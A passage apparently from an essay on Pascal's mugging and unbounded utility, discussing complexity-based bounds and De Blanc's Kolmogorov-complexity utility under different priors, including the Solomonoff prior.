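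The limit is much weaker if the planets can differ. A mugger could promise to build 3^^^^3 planets and use coin flips to vary each one. The promise is still short, but the result would almost certainly have a complexity of at least about 3^^^^3 bits, so its utility could be that large under the rule. The agent is safe only if it doesn't value this variety, or if the number of valuable variations is finite, as it is for humans. In the finite case, counting each variation once is another way of bounding utility.

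De Blanc suggested that utility could equal the Kolmogorov complexity of the agent's perceptions, and wrote that this unbounded utility would have a finite expected value. This holds for the example prior in his paper, which lists programs and gives the i-th one a weight of about 2^−i. A 20-bit program comes after about a million shorter ones, so its weight is below 2^−1,000,000.

Under the Solomonoff prior, the same program has a weight of 2^−20. The worlds that each show n zeros and then ones forever are enough to make the expected value infinite, just as they made this prior's entropy infinite.
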